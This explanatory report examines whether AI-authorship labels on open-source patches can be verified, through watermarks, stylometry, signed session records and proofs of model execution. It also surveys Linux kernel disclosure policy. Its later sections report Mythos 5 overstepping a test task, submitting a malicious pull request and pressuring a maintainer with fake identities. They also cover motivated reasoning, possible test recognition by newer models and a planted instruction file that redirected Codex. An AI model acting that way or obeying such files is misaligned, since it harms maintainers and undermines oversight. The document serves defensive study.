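A mark needs to be hard for contributors to remove if a project uses it to enforce a ban on AI-written code, but hard for outsiders to forge if the project uses it to give a model's patches easier review. An attacker who types "claude" into a commit would also add a matching watermark if they could.

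It is difficult to make a watermark that resists both removal and forgery. If the tokens it favours depend on the last few words, changing one word disturbs the pattern after it, so rewording removes much of the mark. If the favoured set never changes, the mark survives rewording, but outsiders can learn it from enough samples. Carmona and colleagues tested existing watermarks against attackers who knew the design but not the key, and each was weak against either removal or forgery. In a test of Google's SynthID on a small open model, forgery succeeded 6% of the time, while paraphrasing removed about two-thirds of the signal. They also proposed a design that loses about half its signal on its weaker side.

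When a watermark is used to vouch for a patch, SynthID's weakness, that its mark can be lost, does less harm than a weakness to forgery would. An honest contributor whose patch has lost its mark just gets an ordinary review, whereas a forged mark is false evidence in the attacker's favour. But a low forgery rate may only mean that nobody has tried the right method yet. *RLSpoofer* (2026) reports a 62% success rate in forging a different text watermark, compared with 6% for an earlier method.

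Besides forgery, a project that trusts marked patches has to worry about editing, because a mark that survives harmless edits will survive harmful ones too. In the xz case, one tiny typing error switched off a security feature. A change that small would hardly move z in a long patch, because z measures how many of the model's token choices remain, not what the change does. A signature, by contrast, fails after any edit, even if Dana only corrects a spelling mistake in a comment. No single check can both accept Dana's edited patch as the model's work and prove that nobody has edited it.

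### Marks that anyone could check

Anyone who can check an ordinary watermark can also produce it, because both require the same secret key. The AI company therefore has to keep the key to itself and run the detector. Choi and colleagues point out that even then, people can use the detector's yes-or-no answers to check whether they have removed a mark. They suggest limiting repeated queries about the same file and keeping logs. These measures make abuse harder but don't prevent it, and a maintainer who keeps revising a patch might also hit the limits.

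*Ideal Attribution and Faithful Watermarks for Language Models* (2025) describes a watermark that avoids the shared secret. The company makes a digital signature with its private key and hides it in the model's choices using a pseudorandom code, which makes a message look random but keeps it readable after some damage. Anyone with the public key can check the signature, so in principle the company could open checking to everybody.

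The proof applies to an idealised model in which every next symbol is equally likely, which is far from true of code. Space is also a problem. A common kind of digital signature takes 512 bits. In the tests of the 24-bit identifier, GPT-4.1's Python files had room for about 0.85 bits per line, so a signature would need roughly 600 lines before any error correction. A mark added during generation might fit more bits per line, for example by using comments, but a three-line patch would still be too short. Trying to fit in more information can also break the program. The watermark that left only 13.3% of programs working in the *RMCW* test was based on a pseudorandom code.

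"Unforgeable" also means different things in different papers. *Mitigating Watermark Forgery in Generative Models via Randomized Key Selection* (2025) counts any text as a forgery if the detector accepts it and the model didn't produce it. By that definition, Dana's lightly edited patch is a forgery if it still passes. *Unforgeable Watermarks for Language Models via Robust Signatures* (2026) uses a looser definition, under which accepted text only has to be close to something the model wrote. Its scheme can therefore accept text with honest edits, which earlier signature-based watermarks could not, but it can also accept a genuine patch with a small malicious edit and still be working as designed.

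An AI company that only wants to vouch for its agent's patches can sign them openly, as GitHub does for Copilot's cloud agent, without hiding a watermark in the code. Watermarks are more useful when the label identifying the model is missing or someone has a reason to omit it.

### Do AI companies watermark code?

Major AI companies have begun to watermark their models' output, mainly to comply with Article 50 of the EU's AI Act, which has been enforced since 2 August 2026. Article 50 requires companies to mark AI output in a form that machines can detect, according to InfoQ's *Major Frontier Model Providers Adopt Watermarking Tech to Comply with EU Regulation* (2026). ACS, Australia's professional body for computing, reports an exception for very short text, which might cover many patches.

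Anthropic gives the most detail. Its *How Claude marks AI-generated content* lists Claude Code among the products whose output carries the watermark, along with current models such as Claude Fable 5.2 and many older ones. So at least one leading company watermarks code, although the mark is sparse.

In early December 2026, few outsiders could check for the watermark. Anthropic's text detector was in private preview for regulators, law enforcement, journalists, fact-checkers, independent researchers, educational organisations and European civil society groups. Selected companies could also use it to check their own Claude output. Volunteer maintainers weren't on the list, though anyone could register interest and Anthropic planned to widen access.

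A maintainer who did get access to the detector would learn only how likely it is that Claude was involved, not which Claude model was used or who used it. The detector also can't distinguish code that Claude wrote from code that Claude heavily edited, so a patch first written by someone else could carry a genuine mark. Heavy editing or a short text can hide the mark, so a negative result wouldn't prove that a "claude" label was false. The detector would probably have been little help with IronWorm's commits, which were small.

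The other large companies' use of text watermarks is less clear. ACS reports that Google already uses SynthID in most of the text its AI generates. According to Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026), OpenAI's watermarking efforts in August were still mostly for images and audio. By November, Carmona and colleagues listed OpenAI with Google and Anthropic as companies that watermark text. None of these reports shows how much of any watermark ends up in patches from Jules or Codex, or whether a maintainer could test for it.

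### Recognising a model by its style

Style analysis needs no cooperation from the company that made the model. A program learns the habits of different authors from examples, then guesses who wrote a new piece of code.

In *Open-Source Intelligence for Code Provenance*, Rashidi (2026) collected 528 solutions to 31 security-related programming tasks, 117 posted by people on Stack Overflow and 411 written by nine open-weight models. A classifier that relied mostly on simple features, such as length and the number of imports, distinguished human from model code with 93% accuracy. But guessing "model" every time would have scored 78%, while mislabelling every human solution.

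The classifier may have learned to tell complete programs from fragments rather than model code from human code. Its strongest clues were the sample's size, whether it contained functions and how many imports it had. Model solutions averaged 50 lines and Stack Overflow answers 14, because the models wrote complete programs and people posted fragments. A patch's length depends on the bug, whoever writes it, so these clues would mostly disappear. Many of the human answers were also old, a weakness shared with Wang and colleagues' estimate of how much code AI writes.

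Identifying the model was much harder. The classifier picked the right model out of seven 48% of the time, compared with 17% for always guessing the most common one. It tended to confuse models from the same family. The test included none of the commercial models whose names attackers are likely to forge, and it assumed that one of the seven had written each sample. Maintainers have no such list of possible models, and companies release new ones every few months. Rashidi warns against basing any decision with serious consequences on the classifier alone.

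A project could more easily check whether a new commit resembles earlier ones under the same name. Ravich and Fire (2026), in *Stylometric Defenses Against Author Impersonation in Software Repositories*, trained a model on 398,505 Linux kernel commits by 4,474 people. The model turns each commit's code and message into a list of numbers, and it was trained to produce similar lists for commits by the same person. A commit is suspicious if its list differs greatly from those of its supposed author's recent work. On pairs of commits from people who were not in its training data, the model scored an AUROC of 0.93 at telling whether the same person had written both.

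To simulate impersonation, Ravich and Fire put the wrong name on 10% of the test commits. With false alarms held to 1%, the system caught 63% of these from the code alone, 77% from the commit message alone and 74% from both together.

Far fewer than one in ten real commits are forged. If 1 commit in 10,000 were forged, a reviewer would have to check about 100 false alarms for a 77% chance of finding it. Ravich and Fire therefore propose using the system to rank commits for human review, never to block them automatically.

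The system was tested on two real attacks, including the 2021 attack on PHP, which involved two forged commits. In a queue of 26,680 commits, it ranked 248 genuine ones above the first forgery and 274 above the second. That would narrow a search a great deal, but PHP's developers had spotted the forgeries within hours without it.

The other was ForceMemo, a 2026 campaign in which attackers took over developers' accounts and replaced the contents of existing commits, keeping the victim's name and the original date. The system could score only 28 of the 62 known forgeries, because the developers impersonated in the other 34 had too little history. In the median case, it ranked one genuine commit above the forgery. In the worst case, it ranked 126 out of 300 above the forgery, in a project where the impersonated account had no consistent style to compare against.

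The study didn't test attackers who imitate their victim. This matters because the commit message was, on average, more informative than the code and is also easier to copy. Writing working code in someone else's style takes more effort, though an AI model might now do much of that too.

Ravich and Fire also didn't identify or remove AI-assisted commits, so nobody knows how those commits affected the results. A developer who starts letting Claude Code write both the code and the commit messages could easily look like an impostor compared with their earlier work. The name "claude" would be even harder to check this way, because many people use it, the model behind it changes several times a year, and a project may have only a handful of genuine commits to compare.

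## If a patch really came from the model, is it safe?

Watermarks and coding style can only suggest which model wrote a patch. Even if every patch labelled "Claude" really came from Claude, a patch could still be harmful. The person who asked for it might have wanted a backdoor, a planted file might have misled the model, someone might have tampered with the developer's tools, or the model might have got the fix wrong. In July 2026, a real model also submitted a malicious patch that nobody had asked for.

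### How a provider could vouch for a patch

An AI company could back up its label in at least three ways.

| Method | What it covers | Status in late 2026 | What a checker sees of private code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official agent account | The finished commit | In use, for example by Copilot's cloud agent | The commit, and any session log the checker can open |
| Signed session record | The request, what the agent read and did, and the result | Mostly proposed | Possibly everything the agent read |
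| Proof of model execution | One model's response to one request | Research | The whole request in some designs, only a hash in others |

The official account is the simplest case. GitHub already signs every commit from Copilot's cloud agent, and the signature reveals nothing beyond the commit. Each commit also links to a session log, which is meant to show why Copilot made the change, so in a private project the log will probably contain some of the project's code. The signature covers the link, which is part of the commit message, but not the log.

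A signed session record would close that gap. *Agentic process evidence* (2026) proposes building one on in-toto, the framework for signed statements that SLSA's attestations also use. Companies already publish lists of the components in their software, and some of these lists can name an AI model. But they don't record how the software was made, so nobody can use them to trace a change to a particular session or confirm that a person checked it. A company with private code could publish only a hash of the session record and show the record itself to an auditor.

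A signature on such a record doesn't prove that the record was true when it was signed. *EVM-Anchored Provenance for AI-Assisted Code Evolution* (2026), which describes a system for logging AI-assisted development on a blockchain, acknowledges that someone can make up the content before the system records it. A record signed on Dana's own computer would again show only what Dana claimed. The AI company can sign records on its own servers instead, but it sees only what passes through them.

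Session logs are also long, so people will want summaries. *Bridging the Gap on AI-Assisted Scientific Software Development Through Transparency and Traceability* (2026) reports that AI-written summaries of these logs left out or obscured some of the agent's decisions. Extra instructions to the agent can preserve more of them, but a reviewer who needs to know why the agent did something should probably read the full log.

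### Proving which model ran

The third method addresses a different risk, that the AI company did not use the model it advertised. A customer who sends a request to a hosted model gets back only text, so the provider could quietly substitute a cheaper model. *Sable* (2026) lists four kinds of evidence that could rule this out: trusted hardware, a second party that runs the model again, statistical fingerprints of the computation, and a cryptographic proof.

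With trusted hardware, a protected part of the processor signs a statement about what it ran. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) describes a research design that signs separate statements about the model, each input and the output, and links them so that a change to any one can be detected. The statement about an input contains only a hash of that input. An outsider could therefore confirm that the model used a particular private file without seeing it, but would still have to trust the hardware.

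A cryptographic proof avoids that. It relies only on mathematical assumptions, and anyone can check it later without the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. But these proofs are slow to generate. *Sable* cites an earlier system that took up to fifteen minutes to prove a single response from a model with 13 billion parameters. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) proves only a sample of the computation, yet this still took 94.8 seconds for a model with 1.1 billion parameters and a context of eight tokens. Doubling the context raised the time only to 99.0 seconds, because it depends mostly on the size of the model.

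Faster methods provide less certainty. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) has the provider commit to a record of the whole computation and then reveal a few randomly chosen parts. This cuts the proving time from minutes to milliseconds, but the guarantee is statistical. In *TensorCommitments*, Baser, Sadeghi and colleagues (2026) report that their scheme adds 0.97% to the provider's running time on LLaMA 2, an older open model, and that checking takes another 0.12%.

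*FlashProve-Next* (2026) is aimed at commercial models, whose owners want to keep the weights and design secret. Anyone with an ordinary computer could check its proof using the request, the response and a published identifier for the model. A coding agent's request usually includes the files it is working on, so sharing the request with a checker is fine for open-source work but awkward for private code.

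The proposed proof would also pass if a small share of tokens, below a public threshold, broke the model's sampling rule. This tolerance is reasonable for detecting a provider that swaps in a cheaper model, since the swap would affect nearly every token. It is less reassuring for a patch, because one wrong character switched off a security feature in xz. An agent also calls its model many times while writing a patch, so a proof about one response would cover only part of the work.

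Most maintainers probably don't need any of this. They are worried about a stranger using Anthropic's name, not about Anthropic lying about which model it ran, and a plain signature from the company's servers would protect them against that kind of impersonation.

### What the proof leaves open

*From Agent Output to Authorized Transition* (2026) treats signed build records as strong evidence of what a piece of software is and how it was made, but warns against automatically taking them as proof of human authority or safety. The same limits apply to a signed AI patch.

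A provider can confirm which account requested a patch, but not who was using the account or why they wanted the change. An attacker can therefore ask the real agent for harmful code and get a patch correctly labelled as coming from that agent.

The provider also can't promise that the text the model read was trustworthy. In October 2026 the security company Forever Security described an instruction file found in a customer's Downloads folder. Coding agents read such files automatically and follow them as if the user had written them. According to anoni.net's *A backdoored extension and malicious instruction files in AI coding tools* (2026), this one looked like ordinary engineering guidelines but told Codex to install a malicious npm package. Forever's product blocked the package, and npm has since removed it.

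Codex follows these files only in trusted folders, and Downloads becomes trusted once someone has used the agent there. Keeping agents out of that folder would have prevented the problem. When Forever's researchers recreated the attack, Codex ran the program named in the file in more than 90% of attempts. Forever has an interest in this result because it sells protection against this kind of attack. None of the reports describe Codex writing a bad patch because of the file, but a proof of origin would have correctly shown that anything it wrote under the file's influence came from Codex.

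### A malicious patch that nobody requested

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government body that tests advanced models, often before their release. In July 2026 it was comparing two simulated computer networks in which an agent has to find a piece of protected data. It ran the exercise 122 times with seven models. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents went beyond the task in 10 of those runs and took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations on the live internet.

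| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

In the worst case, Mythos 5 opened a pull request containing malicious code on a real open-source project, then used invented identities to press the maintainer to accept it. This is the test mentioned earlier, in which an agent used a false second account. The maintainer refused. A member of the public also suspected the code and opened it only in an isolated environment.

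AISI's security team discovered these actions on 28 July, three days after the first, when its general monitoring detected unusual data leaving a test system. The team stopped every run within an hour of the alert. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but said the margin between failure and success was narrow in several cases because it depended on people being careful. Monitoring of the test as it ran could have caught the behaviour sooner, and tighter limits on internet access would have prevented most of it.

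The pressure on the maintainer resembles the emails that Jigar Kumar and Dennis Ens sent to Lasse Collin. Someone had probably planned the attack behind those emails for years, whereas nobody at AISI wanted a malicious patch. The model tried to get one merged to finish an unrelated exercise. A label that read "written by Mythos 5" would have been accurate but would not have exposed the problem, and neither would knowing who had made the request and that their purpose was legitimate.

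AISI attaches several caveats to these findings:

- It had deliberately given the agents internet access, and the companies' filters against cyber misuse were off. Neither model is on sale in that form.
- In some runs, an error in the instructions led the agent to believe that it couldn't solve the exercise without going beyond the task. But agents also misbehaved in runs where they had what they needed.
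- Nobody had told the agents not to use the internet in this way or not to deceive people.
- The number of events is small, and AISI can't estimate how likely such behaviour is elsewhere.
- It is unclear when the agent understood that it was dealing with real people.

The first caveat matters most for labels. An AI company's official agent would normally run with those filters on, so a verified label from the agent's account, unlike one that named only the model, would give some evidence of the conditions in which the model worked.

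### How often models do this in simulations

AISI and Anthropic each investigated the last caveat further. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms that Mythos 5 went out of bounds in nine of its 43 runs. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026), Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues reran the incident for AISI in a simulation with no internet access. They edited the model's notes on its earlier work, adding more and more evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the exercise.

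After about four such edits, Mythos 5, when asked directly, usually said correctly that an attack would harm a real person and was outside the task. Yet it went ahead with the attack in every trial, even after 16 edits. When the researchers also added a section to the notes telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 trials. So a provider couldn't make its label much safer by asking the model whether its own patch was acceptable.

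The model often gave bad arguments for its actions. For example, it cited a settings file for an AI coding assistant as evidence that the maintainer was an AI, although many human developers keep such a file. All the invalid arguments the researchers found supported the conclusion that the maintainer wasn't real, which would have made it fine to continue. Järviniemi and colleagues call this "motivated reasoning", though they acknowledge having only indirect evidence about its cause.

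They then gave eight models 100 simulated security exercises each, again with the filters off, and measured how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider.

| Model | Company | Share of trials |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 60% |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 32% |
| Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 7% |
| Opus 5 | Anthropic | 1% |
| Mythos 5.1 | Anthropic | 0.3% |
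| Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 0% |

These rates come from exercises built to resemble the incident, so they don't estimate how often an ordinary bug fix contains something malicious. The rate for ordinary fixes is presumably far lower. The comparison between models is uncertain too. GPT-6 Astra concluded in 89% of trials that its tools were returning made-up results, and it might behave differently if it thought the targets were real. Anthropic's newer models did much better than Mythos 5, but they were also much more likely to suspect that someone was testing whether they act as intended. The researchers couldn't tell how much of the improvement came from better behaviour and how much from recognising the test.

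Still, the label "Claude" alone doesn't distinguish Mythos 5 from Mythos 5.1, and in this test one tried to deliver malicious code about 200 times as often as the other.

### The tampered Claude Code extension, 29 October 2026

An attacker can also alter the program around a model that is behaving correctly. Many developers use Claude Code through an extension, an add-on for their code editor. On 29 October 2026, the marketplace run by the code editor Cursor distributed a malicious version of that extension from 2:27 a.m. to 1:35 p.m. Pacific time.

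Cursor's *Security notice*, published the same day, says that Anthropic hadn't developed this version, 2.1.313, and that at most 5,000 users were affected. The extension sent details about the computer and its user to the attacker and tried to install a lasting backdoor. On most machines it lacked the administrator rights to finish the installation, so the attacker couldn't have logged in, but it still left behind the attacker's key and some background programs.

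Cursor's *セキュリティに関するお知らせ*, the Japanese version of the notice, updated on 30 October, adds version 2.1.312, limits the problem to Windows and macOS, and no longer gives a number of users. The update also changed the hashes that identify the malicious files, so anyone who searched their computers using only the first notice's hashes should search again. Cursor also warns that removing the extension may not be enough, because the background programs keep running without it, and its notice includes cleanup tools.

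Cursor removed the malicious version, temporarily shut the marketplace, replaced its keys and worked with a hosting company to take the attacker's server offline. It hasn't explained how it noticed the tampering. According to anoni.net, the head of technology at the security company Phorion told Ars Technica that the release came from Anthropic's official account on the marketplace. An Anthropic employee wrote that nobody had broken into Anthropic's own systems, and that someone had used access to Cursor's marketplace to upload the file. As of 2 November, neither company had explained how the attacker was able to upload it.

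This was worse than typosquatting because the name and the account were both real, so a careful user who checked them would have found nothing wrong. Cursor also updates extensions automatically unless the user turns this off, so many victims probably installed the update without choosing to. A one-day delay on updates would have protected them. If the editor had accepted only files signed with a key that only Anthropic held, the attacker would probably have needed more than access to the marketplace.

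Cursor doesn't report that the extension changed anyone's code. But an editor extension can very likely access the files a developer is working on, so a tampered one could alter a patch after the model had written it. The developer would then commit the altered patch with their own name and signature and a Claude label. If Anthropic's servers had signed the model's original output, someone could detect the change by comparing the committed patch with the signed output. The signature wouldn't reveal a false instruction that the extension had added to the request, because the model's answer would still be authentic.

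### Honest mistakes

The most common problem with a patch that really came from an AI is probably an ordinary bug. Schreiber and Tippe (2025), in *Security Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code*, searched public GitHub projects for files with comments crediting one of four AI tools. They ran 7,703 of these files through CodeQL, a program that looks for known kinds of security flaw. It found no flaws in 87.9% of the files and 4,241 in the rest, an average of between four and five per affected file.

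| Language | Share of files with a flaw, depending on the tool |
|---|---|
| Python | 16.18% to 18.50% |
| JavaScript | 8.66% to 8.99% |
| TypeScript | 2.50% to 7.14% |

These figures are mainly of historical interest, because Schreiber and Tippe collected the files in February 2024, over 90% of them were attributed to ChatGPT, and models have improved a great deal since. The study looked at files rather than patches and had no human code for comparison, so it can't show whether the AI code was better or worse than what people would have written. Two earlier user studies that it cites had opposite results on that point. In one, people with an AI assistant wrote less secure code and were more confident in it, while in the other, people with an assistant wrote more secure code.

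CodeQL also can't check whether a program does what its users need. A fix can contain no known security flaw, pass every test and still be wrong. Suppose the agent repairs Dana's date library by treating every fourth year as a leap year. The fix passes its test, which checks 2024, and would pass a test of every year from 1901 to 2099. But 2100 won't be a leap year, so the library would wrongly accept 29 February 2100, and someone calculating the end of a long lease could get the wrong day.

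More tests of the same kind wouldn't help, because the agent that misunderstood the rule also wrote the test. Leith's count of errors caught by the AI's own tests likewise leaves out every error that those tests shared. A reviewer who knows the leap-year rule would help, or a test that somebody else wrote from the calendar's definition. A verified label wouldn't reveal the error, since Dana's agent really did write the fix.

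### What a true label is still good for

It may be too much to expect a label naming the model to prove that a patch is safe. The maker's name on a car part doesn't prove that the part is sound, but it is useful when something goes wrong. In the same way, a label on a patch can help with accountability, recalling faulty patches and investigation, though the comparison fits some of these uses better than others.

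A verified agent label is least useful for accountability. *Bridging the Gap on AI-Assisted Scientific Software Development Through Transparency and Traceability* treats the person directing the agent as the author of the contribution, however much of the code the agent wrote, and requires someone else to verify it. That seems right, because a model can't be held responsible later for a mistake. The label therefore helps only if it also identifies a person, as Copilot's does by naming whoever set the task. The provider's records can do more because they tie a request to a customer's account, which discourages attackers from using the official agent. A stolen account would remove much of that deterrent.

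There is a stronger case for using labels to recall faulty patches. Suppose a provider discovers that one version of its model has been getting leap years wrong. To use invented numbers, a project with 5,000 commits might have 300 from that provider's agent, 40 of them from the faulty version. With reliable labels, maintainers could recheck 40 commits instead of 5,000. With free-text labels, they would miss patches whose label somebody had removed and waste time on patches falsely attributed to the model. But the label has to name the exact version, or maintainers would have to recheck all 300. It also has to survive the merge, and squashing commits often removes it.

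Investigators probably gain the most. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes how Anthropic looked, between July and September 2026, for cases in which its models had broken into real systems during security tests. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents, but the search had missed a set of transcripts that contained a fourth, from January. Anthropic then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts and had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked relevant. This larger search found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

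Only whoever holds the records can run a search on that scale. Outsiders have to rely on the company to look thoroughly, and the first search shows that even a company that wants to find a problem can miss it. These transcripts came from Anthropic's own testing and training. A provider may keep customers' sessions for a shorter time, or may not be allowed to search them.

The records can also mislead investigators. Järviniemi and colleagues point to an earlier Anthropic incident in which the company's monitoring would probably not have flagged Mythos 5, because the model's faulty reasoning made its actions look justified. A signed session record would preserve that reasoning unchanged, so an investigator would still need to compare it with what the model did.

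## How should a project treat a patch that carries an AI label?

A true label can help a project recall or investigate patches it has already accepted, but when a patch arrives, the maintainer often can't tell whether its label is true. The most sensible policy is to keep the label as a record and review the patch as closely as one from a stranger.

### What projects ask of contributors

The Linux kernel project changed its rule on AI code twice in 2026. According to It's FOSS's *AI Code Gets Approved in the Linux Kernel… But With Strings Attached* (2026), the first version came out of the 2025 Maintainers Summit, a yearly meeting of senior kernel developers. They agreed that a person must answer for every patch and that contributors should disclose their tools. Sasha Levin, who had pushed for a written rule, promised to draft one but didn't commit to enforcing it.

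In that version of the Linux kernel documentation, released with Linux 7.0, contributors were asked to add an "Assisted-by" line with the agent's name and the model's version. By September they were asked to write only "Assisted-by: LLM". On 8 October, attendees at the next Summit agreed to drop the line, and by November the section about it was gone from the documentation.

Both changes kept the human sign-off. With a "Signed-off-by" line, contributors certify that they have the right to submit the code, under a short statement called the Developer Certificate of Origin. The Linux kernel documentation still says that "AI agents MUST NOT add Signed-off-by tags". The person who signs off must review all the AI-generated code and take full responsibility for it. An agent that finds a bug also may not send the report itself. But a sign-off is free text, like the author field, so it doesn't prove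 who signed.

Kernel maintainers still want to know how contributors made a patch. Linux Stans' *Linux Kernel Quits Making Devs Admit AI Use. Linus Explains* (2026) reports that the Summit suggested putting this in the cover letter, the message that introduces a set of patches. Linuxiac's *Linus Torvalds Rejects AI Coding Bans as Linux Rethinks Disclosure Rules* (2026) reports that the kernel's separate guidance on generated content also stays in force. According to a July message on the kernel mailing list, the guidance calls for contributors to disclose code-generation tools.

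Other projects ban AI-written code. Findy Network's *Autonomous LLMs Compromise Open Source Trust* listed four in December 2025, and their rules may have changed since.

| Project and date | What the contributor must do | Who answers for the patch | Can the project detect a false statement? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linux kernel, early 2026 | Name the agent and model version | The person who signs off | No |
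| Linux kernel, September 2026 | Write "Assisted-by: LLM" | The person who signs off | No |
| Linux kernel, November 2026 | Disclose AI use, preferably in the cover letter | The person who signs off | No |
| Fedora, May 2026 | Accept full accountability for AI-assisted work | The contributor | Not from the policy alone |
| Gentoo, December 2025 | Submit no AI-generated or AI-assisted code | The contributor | Rarely |
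| NetBSD, December 2025 | Commit no code created with AI tools | The developer who commits it | Rarely |
| QEMU, December 2025 | Submit nothing containing AI-generated code | The contributor | Rarely |
| Cloud Hypervisor, December 2025 | Attest that a human wrote the code | The contributor | Rarely |

The reasons for the bans differ. Gentoo, a Linux distribution, cited copyright, quality and ethics. QEMU, a hardware emulator, was partly concerned about the Developer Certificate of Origin, presumably because contributors can't easily certify where a model's code came from.

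A ban on AI contributions removes the incentive to forge an AI label, because the label would be grounds for rejection, but an attacker can leave it off. In the forum discussion *Will FreeBSD adopt a No-AI policy or such?*, one participant argued that a ban is a useful signal even if it doesn't stop everyone. Honest contributors may well respect the project's wishes, but a ban offers no protection against dishonest ones.

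### The argument over labels

Kernel developers spent much of July 2026 arguing about whether to keep the "Assisted-by" line. Greg Kroah-Hartman, a senior maintainer, wanted it so he would know when to review a patch as AI-assisted work. He didn't mind which model contributors named, and suggested they could make up a name. If he suspected someone had left the line off, he could ask, and a contributor who lied would be to blame.

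Other people wanted labels for audits. When an early test version of Linux 7.3 was unusually large, Linux's creator, Linus Torvalds, half-jokingly blamed AI. Constantin (2026), in *Torvalds blames AI for Linux 7.3-rc2, mostly in jest*, pointed out that the kernel already had a label that could have helped to show whether he was right, but nobody had checked it. After the October decision, the blog post *Corporate Linux* (LPAR, 2026) complained that if the kernel gets noticeably worse, people won't easily be able to tell whether AI-written code is responsible.

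Jeff Layton, who proposed removing the requirement, argued that many people didn't follow it, that the label was free advertising for AI companies, and that nobody had explained why the kernel was collecting the information (quoted in Stoakes, 2026). Theodore Ts'o added that some developers use unreleased models whose names aren't public (quoted in Carvalho Chehab, 2026).

Vlastimil Babka raised the more serious objection that a maintainer can't prove someone used AI if they deny it. He argued that the rule therefore mainly penalises people who tell the truth, and that they will stop doing so. Pinchart (2026) replied that hiding AI use has a penalty too, because maintainers who discover the deception will trust that contributor less. He hoped most people who knew the rule would follow it, but admitted he couldn't say which penalty was larger.

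The available figures supported Babka's position. Of 18,533 changes in the Linux 7.3 cycle up to its seventh test version, 1,884, or about 10%, carried the label. At the Summit, the graphics maintainer Dave Airlie guessed that roughly 90% of contributors now use language models. If 90% of changes also had AI help, which doesn't follow from his guess, an unlabelled change would still have had about an 89% chance of being AI-assisted, and a reviewer would have learned almost nothing from the missing label. The count doesn't show how many contributors were hiding their AI use, because some had never read the rule. By October, Kroah-Hartman supported removal.

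The case for audits is somewhat stronger, because even an incomplete record can help investigators find some of the patches they need. Khosravani and Mockus argue that auditing the software supply chain depends on identifying AI contributions, but in their own results, a count based on pull requests misses 79% of the projects where they found Claude Code in commits. The kernel's line had also stopped naming a model by the time the kernel dropped it, so it couldn't have helped anyone recall patches from one faulty version.

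The developers were mostly worried about missing labels, but one of their changes also made forged labels less useful. Corbet (2026), in *[PATCH] coding-assistants* put forward for comment a patch that removed model names, objecting to "free advertising" for AI companies. A name that advertises a model also gives a forger a reputation to exploit. Using "Assisted-by: LLM" instead removes that advantage, because hardly anyone would review a patch less carefully just because an unnamed model had helped.

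At the Summit, Thomas Gleixner half-jokingly proposed a "Not-assisted-by" line instead, and Arnd Bergmann said it would help him decide whom to spend time helping. But anyone could type that line too, including someone who had used an AI.

### Keeping the label without easing the review

A label doesn't have to affect how strictly a project reviews a patch. Even patches from the creator of Linux and a leading model have needed ordinary review. In October 2026 Linus Torvalds posted ten patches meant to help many processors read the same file at once. He said that Claude Code had written the implementation, tests and first documentation under his direction, and he ran the performance tests himself. Slashdot's *Linux Maintainers Can Now Submit AI-Generated Code Without Declaring It* (2026) reports that other developers found a race condition, a bug that appears only when two operations happen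 in an unlucky order, and raised concerns about how the code frees memory.

The label could also be more useful to reviewers if it listed what the model did. Konstantin Ryabitsev, who helps run the kernel's infrastructure, suggested a label such as "LLM [design, codegen, tests]". If the same model wrote the code and its tests, as in the leap-year example, a reviewer has a good reason to write another test. Listing the model's tasks is more helpful than naming the model, and it gives nobody a reason to skip the review.

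A project can put its labelling rule in a file that AI agents read, such as AGENTS.md. Agents often ignore a project's documentation, but in Corbet's discussion of AI-written patches, someone pointed out that they do read certain files, including that one. Adding the rule takes a few minutes and should reduce accidental omissions, though it won't affect anyone determined to lie.

A project that wants to recall patches later can store the exact model version with the pull request and have reviewers look at it only after they decide. Information in the cover letter is more useful to reviewers than to auditors, because it doesn't become part of the commit. A small project can probably manage without recording the version, since it might have only a few hundred commits to recheck and its maintainer has little time to keep careful records.

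### Controls that work whoever wrote the patch

The evidence for these controls comes mainly from attacks they would have stopped or missed. This is weaker than evidence from a trial, and some entries are judgements.

| Control | Evidence from attacks and tests | Cost for one volunteer |
|---|---|---|
| Review by a second person | Would have blocked the Red Hat releases and probably keyv's, but not TanStack's | High, because it needs another person |
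| Protected branches | Could have blocked IronWorm's direct pushes if the stolen account couldn't switch them off | Minutes to set up |
| Closer reading of build files and dependencies | IronWorm changed build settings, and the keyv attacker added editor settings | Low, because few patches touch these files |
| Hiding names from automated reviewers | A forged author made models miss 4% to 33% of flaws they had caught from the code alone | Low, if the reviewing tool allows it |
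| Confirming the sender | Would expose simple impersonation, but not a stolen official account | One message and a wait |
| Waiting a day before installing releases | Would have helped against TanStack, keyv and the tampered Claude Code extension, but not xz | Very low, except for urgent fixes |

A second reviewer offers the broadest protection but is the hardest for a small project to get. Review is tiring even in large projects. Tom's Hardware's *Linux kernel reviewer steps down from memory management duties* reports that one reviewer gave up the role because poor AI-written patches were wasting too much time. A lone maintainer could swap reviews with the maintainer of a related project, but only for releases and changes that affect the build. Each might then read a few patches a month for the other.

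An automated reviewer can read the rest. *Linux Kernel Drops AI Tag Requirement, Uses Meta AI For Code Reviews* (Posch, 2026) reports that even the kernel now uses AI from Meta to review code. Automated review is cheap and probably better than a tired volunteer reading alone, but the reviewing model can miss the same problems as the model that wrote the patch. It also shouldn't be able to approve changes, because an AI reviewer with that power was part of what went wrong in Manifold Security's demonstration.

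A human reviewer who knows the project can ask whether a patch is needed at all. Findy Network describes a contributor who used AI to write an excellent report of a real bug. The proposed fix added about 300 lines and missed the cause, whereas the correct fix added one missing argument to a function call. A project can reasonably ask everyone for small patches, because honest mistakes and malicious additions are both easier to see in them.

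Protected branches are less useful when a project has only one maintainer, because an attacker who takes over that person's account can turn the protection off. They still leave a record of each change and make careless changes less likely, so they are worth having even before a second maintainer joins.

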